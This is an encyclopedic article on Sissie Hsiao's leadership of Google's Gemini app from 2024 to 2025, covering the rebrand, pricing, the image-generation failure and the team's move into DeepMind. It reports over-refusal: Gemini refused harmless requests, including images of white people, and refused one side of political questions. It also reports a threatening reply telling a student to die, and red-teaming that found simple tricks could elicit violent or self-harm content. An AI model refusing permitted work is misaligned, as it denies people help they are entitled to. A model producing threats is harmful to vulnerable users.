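# Sissie Hsiao's leadership of Google's Gemini app, February 2024 to April 2025

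## From Bard to Gemini: the new name, the phone app and the paid plan

Sissie Hsiao is a Google executive who led the company's consumer chatbot from its beginnings until April 2025. Google opened the chatbot to the public in March 2023 as Bard, its answer to OpenAI's ChatGPT, and renamed it Gemini on 8 February 2024. Google also released a phone app and began selling a paid version that day. Over the next fourteen months, Hsiao's team dealt with a public failure in image generation and moved into Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, before Josh Woodward succeeded her.

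### Hsiao's route to the job

According to Google's 2022 speaker biography, Hsiao studied electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley and then worked at Microsoft, where she was a lead program manager on several versions of PowerPoint. She joined Google in 2006 and worked on Search, Docs and Analytics as well as advertising, Abner Li wrote in 9to5Google's *Gemini app gets new boss as it enters ‘chapter 2’*. By the end of her time in advertising, she ran the app, video and display ads business, overseeing both its engineering and its route to market.

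In 2021 she moved to Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant. Li reported in *Google appoints new Assistant, News/Discover, Search, and Payments/NBU leads* that Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president over Search and Ads, had put her in charge of both product and engineering. She replaced Scott Huffman, the head of engineering. Nick Fox, who had overseen product, moved to longer-term projects.

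Dataconomy, covering Hsiao's departure in 2025, dated her time as head of "Gemini apps" from 2021, though neither Gemini nor Bard existed then. In *Why voice AI matters and what’s ahead for Assistant*, Hsiao (2022) signed herself vice president for Google Assistant and wrote that she had led that team "for over a year". Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, but the company kept its own chatbot experiments mostly private because they behaved unpredictably. *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks* (Albergotti, 2025) describes how ChatGPT's release in late 2022 ended that caution and Hsiao led Google's response.

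Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, announced Bard's opening in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023 and called it "an early experiment". Hsiao continued to lead Assistant as well, and a 2023 conference page, Google's *Sissie Hsiao*, listed her as vice president and general manager for "Assistant and Bard". In a memo leaked to CNBC and covered in Gizmodo's *Google Shuffles Assistant Leadership to Focus on Bard AI*, she told staff that Assistant's engineering vice president would now work on Bard.

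In February 2024 Hsiao's title changed to cover "Gemini experiences" and Google Assistant, but her job stayed much the same. Her team was in Knowledge and Information, the division for Search, Ads, Maps and Shopping, which Raghavan ran under the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hsiao was responsible for the product, but Google DeepMind, a separate part of the company under Demis Hassabis, built the Gemini models it depended on.

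### What an app adds to a model

A language model is a mathematical function that engineers fit to a vast amount of data until it can predict what comes next. Hsiao and James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for research, technology and society, illustrated this with the phrase "peanut butter and" in *An overview of the Gemini app*, a public guide that Google last updated in July 2024. The model learns that "jelly" is a more likely next word than "shoelace". Because it predicts words rather than looking up facts, it can write a fluent sentence that is false.

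*Gemini* (Gemini Team, Google, 2023), a technical report that Google updated for the February launch, described the chatbot as a specially trained version of the model together with "the system around it". That system controls the use of outside tools such as Maps and Flights, and it filters and ranks answers. When a user sends a request, the app drafts several replies, drawing on Google Search or other services. It runs a safety check on each draft against Google's policies, ranks the drafts that pass, and shows the best one.

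Post-training, which follows a model's training on its main body of data, does much to make the model usable by teaching it to follow instructions and rules of conduct. The Gemini Team began by collecting prompts that resembled real use. They trained the model on good answers, some written by human experts and some by other models. Human raters then compared alternative answers to the same prompt, and the team used these preferences to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers roughly as people would. In the last stage, the language model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and the training pushed the language model towards higher scores. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Google post-trained one set of models for its chatbot and another for outside developers, so a subscriber who chatted with Ultra and a programmer who rented it were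 using slightly different versions.

The team added safety rules largely through the same process. It listed about 20 types of harm, including hate speech and ungrounded medical advice, gathered requests likely to provoke each one, and trained the model on acceptable replies. For part of this data, a language model revised replies to follow passages of Google's content policy, for instance by staying neutral on elections. Other guidelines aimed to reduce bias by having content reflect Google's "global user base". The main difficulty, which the team acknowledged, was that a flat refusal is harmless but doesn't help the person who asked.

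Google red-teamed Gemini Advanced, the paid version, by having people deliberately try to make it misbehave so that its faults could be fixed. In this work, 164 employees in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations. Tens of thousands of staff also tried the product in the first 14 hours of an internal trial. Outside the company, Google collected feedback from 120 prominent or heavy users, had a vendor recruit another 50, and brought in testers with security backgrounds. Some testing of the underlying model had found that simple tricks could get early versions to go along with requests that promoted violence or self-harm, which the team then worked to mitigate. The team gave no failure rate with the testing figures for Gemini Advanced, so an outsider could not work out how often the finished product still went wrong.

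Testing continued less formally after release. Google invited users to rate any answer, and Manyika and Hsiao said human evaluators also judged the quality of answers and suggested fixes, which Google used in post-training.

### The launch of 8 February 2024

In *Bard becomes Gemini*, Hsiao (2024) explained that Google renamed the chatbot because Bard's mission had always been to give people direct access to Google's AI models, and Gemini was the most capable family of those models. The argument is reasonable, but it left one name to cover the models, the chatbot and the phone app. SiliconANGLE's *Google renames Bard to Gemini and brings it to mobile devices* (2024) reported that Google also renamed Duet AI, its set of AI features for office software, to Gemini for Workspace.

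The free chatbot ran on Pro 1.0, the middle-sized model, and worked in over 40 languages and more than 230 countries and territories. Gemini Advanced gave access to Ultra 1.0, the largest model, in more than 150 countries and territories, but only in English. Hsiao presented Ultra as far better at coding, logical reasoning and following nuanced instructions, and promised paying users more exclusive features. Both versions arrived a week after Google added an image generator to the chatbot.

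The phone app was arguably the bolder step, because on Android it could replace Assistant. For users who downloaded it or opted in through Assistant, saying "Hey Google" would now open Gemini, as would pressing the power button or swiping from a corner on some phones. Gemini appeared as a panel over whatever was on the screen and could answer questions about an article or write a caption for a photograph. It could also set timers, make calls and control smart-home devices. Hsiao promised only "many" of Assistant's voice features, so users who switched could lose some.

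Hsiao was in charge of both Google Assistant and Gemini, and Gemini might now replace Assistant. Liedtke (2024) reported in *Google banishes Bard chatbot for AI rebrand as Gemini* that Assistant would remain available but Google's executives expected Gemini to become the main way people used this kind of technology. Hsiao called the launch "an important first step in building a true AI assistant".

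iPhone owners got less. They had no separate app at first, only a switch inside the existing Google app, which the company planned to roll out over the following weeks. On both kinds of phone the service started in the United States in English. More countries were to follow a week later, along with Japanese and Korean.

### What the AI cost

Google sold Gemini Advanced only as part of a new subscription, the Google One AI Premium plan, which cost $19.99 a month after two free months. Google One was the company's existing storage subscription, and the new plan included 2 terabytes of space and the other benefits of the older Premium plan. Liedtke noted that Google already sold 2 terabytes for $10 a month, which put the price of the AI part at about $10.

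That subtraction holds for anyone who wanted the storage anyway. Such a customer would pay for ten months of the new plan in the first year, or $199.90, against roughly $120 for storage alone. The AI would cost about $80 that year and $120 in each year after. A customer with no use for 2 terabytes was in effect paying the whole $19.99 a month for a chatbot, almost exactly the $20 that OpenAI charged for ChatGPT Plus, which came with no storage. People who already paid for the larger storage plan could add Google's chatbot for roughly half that price.

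The $10 also bought more over time. At launch, Google had only promised Gemini in Gmail, Docs and other office software. By May, according to 9to5Google's *Are you subscribed to Google One AI Premium for Gemini?* (2024), subscribers had writing help in Gmail and Docs, table-building in Sheets, image creation in Slides and custom backgrounds in Meet.

### Did blind raters prefer it?

Hsiao wrote in her post, and repeated in a press briefing, that the paid version was "the most preferred chatbot compared to leading alternatives" in blind evaluations by outside raters. She did not name the alternatives, describe the prompts, or say how many raters took part or how large the margin was. The day before, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of OpenAI's main backer, Microsoft, had told an audience in Mumbai that his side had the best model.

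Hsiao referred readers to the technical report for more detail on safety testing and training, but its main text does not settle the matter. The Gemini Team ran blind side-by-side comparisons, in which raters saw two answers to one prompt without knowing which system had produced which. The results in the main text compare Google's chatbots with each other. On a coding test scored from −1.5 to 1.5, where zero meant no preference, Gemini Advanced beat the free Gemini by 0.13, and the free Gemini beat the Bard of September 2023 by 0.19.

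A separate test of complicated prompts, each with up to dozens of instructions, shows the same order:

| System | Single instructions followed | Prompts followed in full |
|---|---|---|
| Google's older PaLM 2 model, post-trained | 59.5% | 25.5% |
| Gemini with Pro | 77.8% | 38.5% |
| Gemini Advanced with Ultra | 87.4% | 54.1% |

This is decent evidence that subscribers got a better chatbot than free users, but it isn't evidence either way on whether that chatbot was better than ChatGPT.

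The team did compare Ultra with OpenAI's GPT-4 on exam-style tests, though these do not measure which answers people like, and the results depended on the method. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Ultra scored 90.0 percent against GPT-4's 87.3 when the team had each model work through every question 32 times and looked for a consensus. With a simpler method, in which each model saw five worked examples and answered once, GPT-4 led by 86.4 to 83.7. Pichai advertised Ultra as the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, but this was true only with the first method.

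The closest thing to an independent check was Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on visitors' votes between two anonymous answers. Shortly before the launch, The Decoder reported that Bard with a new version of Gemini Pro had entered the ranking in second place, behind GPT-4 Turbo and ahead of two older versions of GPT-4. In late March, Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* listed Gemini Pro in joint fourth place with 1,203 points. Claude 3 Opus, a new model from Anthropic, led with 1,253, and two versions of GPT-4 were within five points of it.

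The Arena used the Elo system from chess, in which a model with a lead of *d* points is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its contests. A 50-point lead implies winning about 57 percent of them, so the gap was modest. The table did not include Gemini Ultra, the model Hsiao had made her claim about.

Ethan Mollick, an outside user with more than a month of early access, judged Gemini Advanced roughly equal to GPT-4 in *Google's Gemini Advanced*, a launch-day issue of the newsletter One Useful Thing. He found it better at explanations and at working with images and search, and worse at using code and at some hard verbal tasks. Although this was one person's impression, as he acknowledged, it fits the rest of the public evidence better than a clear win for Gemini Advanced does. Google's raters may well have preferred Gemini Advanced by some margin, but nobody outside the company could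 check.

### Who signed up

Google had many existing customers to sell to. The day after the launch, 9to5Google (2024) reported that Google One had reached 100 million subscribers. Most of them paid between $2 and $10 a month for storage, according to Liedtke. At its developer conference in May, Google (2024) announced that over 1 million people had "signed up to try" Gemini Advanced in three months.

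That number equals only about 1 percent of Google One's subscribers, and it is not a count of paying customers. The first two months were free, so anyone who had joined after the middle of March was still on trial when Google announced the figure. Customers on storage plans of 5 terabytes or more also had the AI features at no extra cost until the end of July. Google did not disclose how many people stayed once they had to pay.

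Google One later passed 150 million subscribers, according to a Reuters report cited by Chrome Unboxed. AI Premium still cost $19.99. Chrome Unboxed thought the AI plan was almost certainly a significant cause of the growth. It may have been, but the total also includes people who pay only for storage. Google has since renamed the plans again, and Apple's App Store now lists them as Google AI Plus, Pro and Ultra.

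## The image-generation failure of February 2024 and Google's response

In February 2024, Google's chatbot generated images of Black soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms and American Founding Fathers who were not white. It sometimes refused to draw white people. Google disabled the generation of images of people three weeks after launching the feature and did not begin restoring it until late August. Hsiao ran the product, but a product director for the app and executives above her gave the public explanations.

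### Three weeks in February

Google added image generation to Bard on 1 February 2024, the date of its regional announcement, *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). Hetzner (2024), in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, gave the date as 15 February, but people had already been using the generator for two weeks.

Users typed a description, such as a dog riding a surfboard, and Google's image model, Imagen 2, generated a picture of it. The service was free and worked in English in most countries. In its main launch post, *Bard’s latest updates*, Google promised limits on violent and sexual pictures, filters against images of named people, and a digital watermark. It did not explain how the generator would choose a person's race or sex when the user had not specified them, and those choices turned out to be the problem.

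Complaints spread on X around 20 February, some of them about ordinary requests. Allyn reported in *Google races to find a solution* that Deedy Das, a former Google engineer, asked for pictures of an Australian and got three Asian people and a Black person.

The historical pictures drew a stronger reaction. The Washington Post (2024) described a viral post in which Gemini, asked for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America", returned four men in colonial dress: a Native American in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another non-white man. The same account showed an Indian woman and a Black man as popes. Elon Musk, who owns X, amplified such posts, and the New York Post put one of the pictures on its front page.

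Jack Krawczyk, Google's senior director of product management for Gemini Experiences, responded on 21 February that it was "generally a good thing" that Gemini depicted a wide range of people, but that it was "missing the mark here", according to SiliconANGLE (2024). By then Gemini was refusing requests for images of Nazis, Vikings and 19th-century American presidents. The next morning Google paused the generation of all images of people and promised an improved version "soon", Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

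It is unclear how often the fault occurred. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter tried six everyday requests, including a teacher, an engineer and a gay couple, and Gemini drew white people. The test was small, but it showed that Gemini could draw white people when the request didn't specify a race.

### Raghavan's explanation

Raghavan, the senior vice president over Hsiao's division, apologised on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) and blamed the failure on two faults.

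One fault was in the tuning that made Gemini show a range of people. Google has users all over the world, and Raghavan argued that someone who asks for football players, or a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. That works when the person in the image could be anyone. A request for "a Founding Father of America" also names no race, but the Founding Fathers were white. The tuning did not account for such cases, so Gemini varied the race of the people it showed.

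The other fault was excessive caution. Raghavan wrote that the model had come to treat some harmless requests as sensitive and refuse them. One of his examples of a request that Gemini should follow was "a white veterinarian with a dog", which is harmless but mentions race. Gizmodo reported that Gemini at times refused to draw white people but drew Black people without difficulty. Raghavan said Google had not wanted it to refuse any group, but he did not explain why the refusals were so uneven.

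Raghavan also wrote that the model had become more cautious "over time", though the feature was only three weeks old. A trained model's behavior shifts only if someone retrains it or changes the instructions and filters around it. He may have meant changes during development or after launch, but he did not say which.

### How a chatbot can rewrite a request

"Tuning" could cover several techniques. Many outside accounts explained it as rewriting the user's request, which Raghavan did not mention. A chatbot and its image generator are usually separate models. Short requests leave many details open, so the language model often expands them into longer descriptions, which the user may not see, and passes those to the image model.

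Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, examined these longer descriptions in DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. Their request for a banana became several lines about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background. "A group of rich people" became "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people" in front of a mansion. When they asked for only "rich people", the instruction about diversity disappeared.

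Companies add such instructions because image models repeat the stereotypes in their training pictures. Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E for "a successful person" 20 times. None of the expanded descriptions mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, yet all 20 pictures appeared to show a young white man. The Washington Post noted that OpenAI had used a similar technique in 2022, and that adding a word or two to the request costs far less than filtering billions of training pictures or retraining the model. But the system adds the extra words whether the request is for pedestrians or for the Founding Fathers, unless engineers teach it to tell the two apart.

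Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, offered the newspaper two guesses about Gemini. Google might be adding ethnic terms to users' requests, perhaps at random, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of an Indigenous chef". Or Gemini might be generating, for example, ten pictures and showing the four with the darkest skin tones. The first guess better explains the Founding Father pictures. The second method could only choose among pictures already generated, and an image model given the plain request would be unlikely to put a Founding Father in a Native American headdress.

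The most detailed account is Solana's article *Google's Culture of Fear*, published in Pirate Wires and based on interviews with unnamed Google employees. They said Gemini sent each picture request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite it. Engineers had trained this rewriter on examples that another language model generated from several pages of diversity instructions. The rewriter turned a request for an auto mechanic into a list: an Asian mechanic laughing, an African American woman holding a wrench, a Native American in a hard hat. The image model then checked the new wording against the safety rules, generated the pictures and checked those too. One insider said the diversity work took "probably half" of the team's engineering hours. The article is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, and Google has not confirmed these details.

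Raghavan's post also did not confirm that Gemini rewrote requests. Allyn reported as fact that Google had added hidden instructions, but named no source, and Google gave NPR no interview. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* also treated rewriting as fact. The newsletter advertised a podcast with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on "why Gemini rewrites your prompts", which suggests he accepted the premise. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024) quotes him calling the diversity setting "a well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly", which would fit either of Mitchell's guesses. Gemini very likely did rewrite requests, but the evidence consists of the pictures themselves, press reports and the accounts of anonymous insiders.

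### The text answers and the share price

Users soon began sharing Gemini's written answers as well. One user had asked whether Musk posting memes or Adolf Hitler had done more harm to humanity. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) said the reply equated the two men's influence on society. Three Republican senators said Gemini had refused to say which was worse, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Lummis (2024).

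Gemini also answered that it was "difficult to say definitively" whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, according to MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'*. By the time of that report, Gemini answered the same question by stating plainly that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths. Fox Business' *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal* reported that Gemini had called the question of whether paedophilia is wrong "multifaceted".

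A language model wrote these answers, not Imagen 2. Google had trained its models to stay neutral on elections, and that training may have also affected questions with an obvious answer, but this is a guess because Raghavan's explanation was about pictures. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said the company did not know why Gemini "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it. He also thought that ChatGPT and Musk's own chatbot, Grok, would give some strange left-leaning answers if tested deeply enough (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*).

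Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $96.9 billion in market value, or 5.4 percent, in about a week after the pause, according to Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*. The Nasdaq Composite lost 0.6 percent over the same period. If Alphabet had fallen by the same percentage, it would have lost about $11 billion, so roughly $86 billion of the loss was particular to Alphabet. Gemini was the obvious bad news that week, though the share price can't show how much of the loss Gemini caused.

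### Political bias or a failed correction

Many conservative critics thought Google had built its politics into the product, and the uneven refusals and text answers gave them evidence. Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, reported that several former employees agreed and blamed a culture that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of excellence. In a discussion on Lawfare, a site about law and security, the host called the results "entirely deliberate". Solana said people close to the project told him that colleagues had warned the team about "overdiversification" before launch.

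US senators Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J.D. Vance wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, on 3 June 2024. They credited the company with acting quickly on Gemini's images, but objected that it had made no public statement about the text answers, including one in which Gemini would not acknowledge that Hamas had been designated a terrorist organisation. They asked what decisions had led to images of "diverse" Founding Fathers, and whether Google would put factual accuracy above "ideological viewpoints" in future training.

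They also asked whether Google had known about the problems before release. The public evidence conflicts. Brin blamed the failure mostly on a lack of thorough testing, which implies that Google missed the problem, whereas Solana's sources implied that it went ahead despite warnings. These accounts could both be true if, as those sources complained, Google's teams rarely talked to one another.

Reed Albergotti, who broke the news of Pichai's memo to staff, took a different view in Semafor. He thought nobody at Google had intended Gemini to depict the Pope as a woman or to treat Musk as morally equivalent to Hitler. In his view, Google had tried to make its product less biased but, while hurrying to keep up with competitors, had botched the guardrails, the rules added on top of the underlying model.

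The pictures of Nazi soldiers support him, since a company trying to flatter minorities is unlikely to have wanted them. They also suggest crude engineering. According to Allyn, Gemini blocked requests for Nazis but would draw a "1940s German soldier". Meta's image generator also drew racially diverse Founding Fathers, as Baum and Villasenor pointed out, so the mistake was not unique to Google's culture. In 2015, Google's photo app had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and Das, the former engineer, thought the diversity instructions were meant to prevent a similar scandal.

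Haste may partly explain the failure. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the staff involved probably lacked the resources to do the work properly in the time available. Yash Sheth, a former Google engineer, told NPR that the company tested its products at length but on its own employees, who were "in the same bubble".

Albergotti is probably right about the pictures. Google deliberately made Gemini vary the people it drew, as Raghavan openly said, but there is no good evidence that anyone wanted historically false pictures. But Albergotti went too far in writing that the affair "isn't really about bias". Deciding which human differences a picture should vary is a value judgement, and Pichai himself told staff that some responses had "shown bias". The text answers are harder to judge because Google never publicly explained what caused them.

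### Hsiao's own part

Hsiao ran the product in which the failure happened, but little else about her part in it is public. Hetzner, Allyn, Semafor and Platformer did not quote her on the failure or attribute any decision about it to her.

Critics blamed people other than Hsiao. Musk attacked Krawczyk by name, and the technology writer Ben Thompson called for Pichai to resign. Solana's sources could not identify any one person as responsible. Hsiao was accountable for the app as its general manager, but that does not establish who approved the tuning or whether she received any warning.

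### Pichai's promises and the return of people

Pichai wrote to staff on the evening of 27 February, and Google confirmed the memo was genuine. He called the offensive and biased responses, in both text and pictures, "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes, revised product guidelines, a better launch process, "robust evals and red-teaming", and technical recommendations. Evals are tests of how a model behaves. The memo gave no details or deadlines for any of these measures.

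The day before, Hassabis had told a conference in Barcelona that he hoped to restore the feature within a few weeks, according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). In early March, Brin was quoted as saying that Gemini should already be "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered. The original trouble, however, had come from requests that Google's testing had not dealt with.

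Google took six months to begin restoring Gemini's ability to generate images of people. SiliconANGLE's *Google updates Gemini with new image generation model, custom Gem chatbots* (2024) dates the announcement to 28 August 2024. All users would get a new image model, Imagen 3, but only paying customers would be able to generate images of people at first. Google's *New in Gemini* offered an "early access version" of this feature to Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise users over the following days, starting in English.

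The announcement is also the best public evidence of what became of Pichai's promises:

| Pichai's promise | What Google disclosed in August |
|---|---|
| Structural changes | Nothing |
| Updated product guidelines | "Clear product principles"; no photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, no minors, and no excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes |
| Improved launch processes | A gradual release, but nothing about how Google now approved a launch |
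| Evals and red-teaming | Better sets of test cases and new red-teaming exercises, without results |
| Technical recommendations | Imagen 3 and unspecified "technical improvements" |

Google moved Hsiao's team into Google DeepMind in October 2024, but Pichai's memo promising structural changes does not show whether he already had such a move in mind.

The gradual release was the easiest change for outsiders to verify. In February Google had given the generator to users in most of the world at once, for free, but in August it started with a much smaller group and asked for feedback before expanding access. The company did not say whether Gemini still rewrote requests to vary the people in its pictures. It warned that some images would still be imperfect and said it aimed to bring pictures of people to more users and languages "soon".

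## The move of the app team into Google DeepMind, October 2024

On 17 October 2024, Pichai moved Hsiao's team out of Knowledge and Information and into Google DeepMind. Until then, the team that built the Gemini app and the teams that built its models had worked in separate parts of Google and shared no boss below Pichai.

### What each team needed from the other

An app team can redesign a screen or add a connection to Gmail without changing the model, but to change how the model answers usually takes more post-training. The model-builders also needed to know where their model failed in ordinary use, and the app was a good place to learn this.

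Manyika and Hsiao listed among the app's known faults that Gemini could refuse a question about one side of a political issue but answer one about the other. They called such a refusal a "false positive", meaning the model had mistaken a reasonable request for a forbidden one. If a user marks the refusal as bad, evaluators can judge what went wrong and suggest a fix. Their work can enter post-training as an example answer for the model to copy, or as a ranked pair of answers for the reward model. Google then has to test the retrained model, partly to make sure it hasn't started answering requests it should refuse, before releasing it in the app.

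Before October 2024, such a complaint began in one division, but fixing the problem depended on another. Manyika and Hsiao ended their guide by thanking colleagues in the app team, Google DeepMind, Trust and Safety, and Google Research. Google has not explained how these groups divided the post-training work.

### The regrouping of April 2024

Pichai had already begun to bring some of these groups together. In April 2024, he told staff in *Building for our AI future* that every team building AI models in Google Research would join Google DeepMind. This would put the work that needed the most computing power in one place and give each product division a single point of access to the models.

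Pichai also moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to the people building the models. Other responsibility teams had recently gone to the central Trust and Safety group, which was doing more testing. Google was standardising its requirements for launching AI features and spending more on red-teaming. Pichai did not mention the image failure, but these measures closely match the structural changes and better launch process he had promised staff after it.

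The app team remained outside Google DeepMind and used its models as Search and Android did, although the team's whole product was a way for people to talk to those models.

### The note of 17 October

Pichai announced in *The AI opportunity* (2024) that Hsiao's team would move under Demis Hassabis. Mobile World Live reported that Hsiao would report to Hassabis directly. Raghavan gave up Knowledge and Information to become Google's chief technologist, advising on technical direction. Nick Fox replaced him as head of Knowledge and Information. Fox had overseen the product side of Google Assistant before Hsiao took it on in 2021.

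The Assistant teams that worked on devices and the home moved to Platforms and Devices, a division Pichai had created in April 2024 from Google's Android and hardware groups. He wanted them closer to the products they were building for. Hsiao's title on her Google author page still included both Gemini and Assistant when the page featured a post from January 2025. By April 2025, according to 9to5Google, she was in charge of "Gemini app and Speech".

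In Platformer's *Google shuffles the search deck*, Casey Newton attributed the Assistant transfer to a Google tradition of "inexplicably redundant and strangely competitive product lines". He joked that Gemini would be working when it powered Assistant and one of the two teams disappeared. The products did overlap, since Google had made Gemini the default assistant on its Pixel 9 phones two months earlier, and a different division would now look after Assistant on other devices.

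There was a practical reason to keep both, at least for a time. Hsiao admitted in *Gemini makes your mobile device a powerful AI assistant* (2024), which introduced the Pixel 9 change, that large language models often made simple tasks "take a moment longer", a drawback for someone who only wants to turn off the lights. But she also promised deeper connections between Gemini and Google Home, and the Assistant teams that worked on the home would no longer be in the same division as her team.

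Newton also warned against reading too much into the reshuffle, since Google reorganises so often. Android Central's *Another major Google reorg shifts its AI teams around* (2024) counted it as the second major reorganisation that year. Neowin's *Google moves Gemini app team under DeepMind to better compete with OpenAI* gave a motive in its headline that Pichai had not. Newton had heard that staff had long expected the app's move, which continued the effort to bring research and products together that began when Google DeepMind was created in 2023.

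This part of the reorganisation lasted. According to AI Engineer's account of a talk by Google's Logan Kilpatrick, Google also moved the Gemini API, which outside programmers use to access the models, into the lab in early 2025. In 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over the lab from Hassabis and oversee both the models and the app.

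### Did new models reach the app sooner?

Pichai gave three main reasons for moving the app team: better feedback loops, faster deployment of new models in the app, and more efficient post-training. The claim about deployment is the easiest for outsiders to check because Google publishes dates. The table compares the date each model first appeared in Google's developer changelog with the date it arrived in the app, according to Google's *Release updates*.

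| Model | Open to developers | In the app | Wait for app users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 13 December 2023 | 6 December 2023 | None; app a week ahead |
| 1.5 Pro | 9 April 2024 | 14 May 2024 | 35 days |
| 1.5 Flash | 10 May 2024 | 25 July 2024 | 76 days |
| 1.5 Pro-002 | 24 September 2024 | 2 October 2024 | 8 days |
| *Team moves, 17 October 2024* | | | |
| 2.0 Flash Experimental | 11 December 2024 | 11 December 2024 | None |
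| 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 5 February 2025 | 48 days |
| 2.0 Flash, finished version | 5 February 2025 | 30 January 2025 | None; app 6 days ahead |
| 2.0 Pro Experimental | 5 February 2025 | 5 February 2025 | None |
| 2.5 Pro Experimental | 25 March 2025 | 25 March 2025 | None |

Three of the four models released before the move reached app users later than developers, compared with only one of the five released after it. Another model, Gemini-exp-1206, reached subscribers on 17 December. The developer changelog has no entry for it, but if its name gives its release date, as the names of similar models did, developers got it 11 days earlier, on 6 December.

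The pattern fits Pichai's prediction, but it is weak evidence that the move caused the change. The wait had already fallen to eight days before he announced the move, and the first Gemini model had reached Bard before it reached developers under the old structure. Flash Thinking, the slowest arrival after the move, took longer than 1.5 Pro had. Google also changed its release policy. From December it offered app users experimental models, with a warning that they might make mistakes, and a company can release an early preview sooner than a finished product however its teams are organized.

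The app also did not fully support the preview models when they were released. 2.0 Pro Experimental could not access real-time information and did not work with some of the app's features. Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, announced that 2.0 Flash Experimental was available on the web and would come to the phone app "soon". It reached iPhones a week later, on 18 December, according to Android Central's *Gemini update brings 2.0 Flash Experimental model and Google Home, Photos extensions*, and the public Android version came later still.

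### Post-training

Google has not published the staff time or computing power it spent on each new version of the chatbot before and after the move, so the post-training claim cannot be tested directly. The release dates are indirect evidence, because the app often ran a "chat optimized" version of a model, which needed its own post-training. Google released the chat version of 1.5 Pro-002 eight days after the developer version. With 2.0 Flash Experimental, and again with 2.5 Pro, it released both versions on the same day. The extra work was no longer delaying the app, but Google may simply have started it earlier.

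Gemini's answers also improved. Google reported that 2.5 Pro entered LMArena, the renamed Chatbot Arena, in first place "by a significant margin". A year earlier, Gemini Pro had been joint fourth. Post-training with human feedback is meant to produce answers that people prefer, so this was a real gain. But 2.5 Pro was also a new model that worked through problems before answering, and the ranking doesn't show how much of the gain came from that and how much from better post-training, let alone whether the change in reporting lines helped.

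### Feedback and a threatening reply

To judge whether feedback improved, outsiders would need to know how long Google took to fix faults after complaints and how often the same faults came back. Google doesn't publish these figures either. One serious complaint became public less than a month after the move.

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the problems facing ageing adults. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reported that Gemini suddenly called him "a burden on society" and ended its message with "Please die. Please." The Inquirer's *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024) dated the conversation to 13 November. Reddy said the message scared him for more than a day. His sister, who was with him, wanted to throw all her devices out of the window.

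Google told CBS News that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", that this one had violated its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. The family objected to the word "non-sensical". The message was clear, and Reddy feared what it might do to someone who was alone and considering self-harm. Some people online suspected that a user had manipulated Gemini into producing it. Reddy denied provoking it, and Google did not answer CBS News' questions about whether this was possible.

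Two safeguards failed in this conversation. Post-training should have made the model very unlikely to write such a reply, and the app's safety check should have stopped it. Google did not explain either failure, although after the image failure Raghavan had published an account of what went wrong.

The incident is weak evidence that the move made Gemini less safe, because it was a single conversation and the model had probably gone through most of its training before October. It is also weak evidence for the claim about feedback. Google announced a remedy within days, but the complaint had already reached the national press. A fix that fast was more likely a change to the filters than a retrained model, and nobody outside Google could check whether it worked.

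### What the app team delivered

Pichai also hoped to build on the app's "great product momentum". Much of that momentum came from Google I/O, the company's developer conference, on 14 May 2024. Hsiao announced in *Get more done with Gemini* (2024) that subscribers were getting the 1.5 Pro model that day. The model could take in 1 million tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, or about 1,500 pages, and subscribers could now upload their own documents.

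Most of the other announcements were of features still to come. Gemini Live would let people talk to the app aloud and interrupt it. Later in the year, they would also be able to show it their surroundings through the phone's camera. Subscribers would be able to use Gems to make custom versions of Gemini, such as a running coach, by describing what they wanted. A planner would build a holiday itinerary from the flight details in a user's Gmail and suggestions from Maps.

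Hsiao's team delivered two of these while still in Knowledge and Information. Live began rolling out in English to Android subscribers on 13 August, with ten new voices, and Gems followed on 28 August. The camera feature was late, and in March 2025 Google was still preparing to release live video and screen sharing later that month. The app's release log up to 25 March has no entry for the holiday planner.

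The first big release after the move was a free iPhone app, which Marquardt (2024) announced on 14 November in *The Gemini app is now available on iPhone*. It included Live, and iPhone owners no longer had to open Gemini inside another Google app. It came only four weeks after the move, so the team must have done most of the work before moving.

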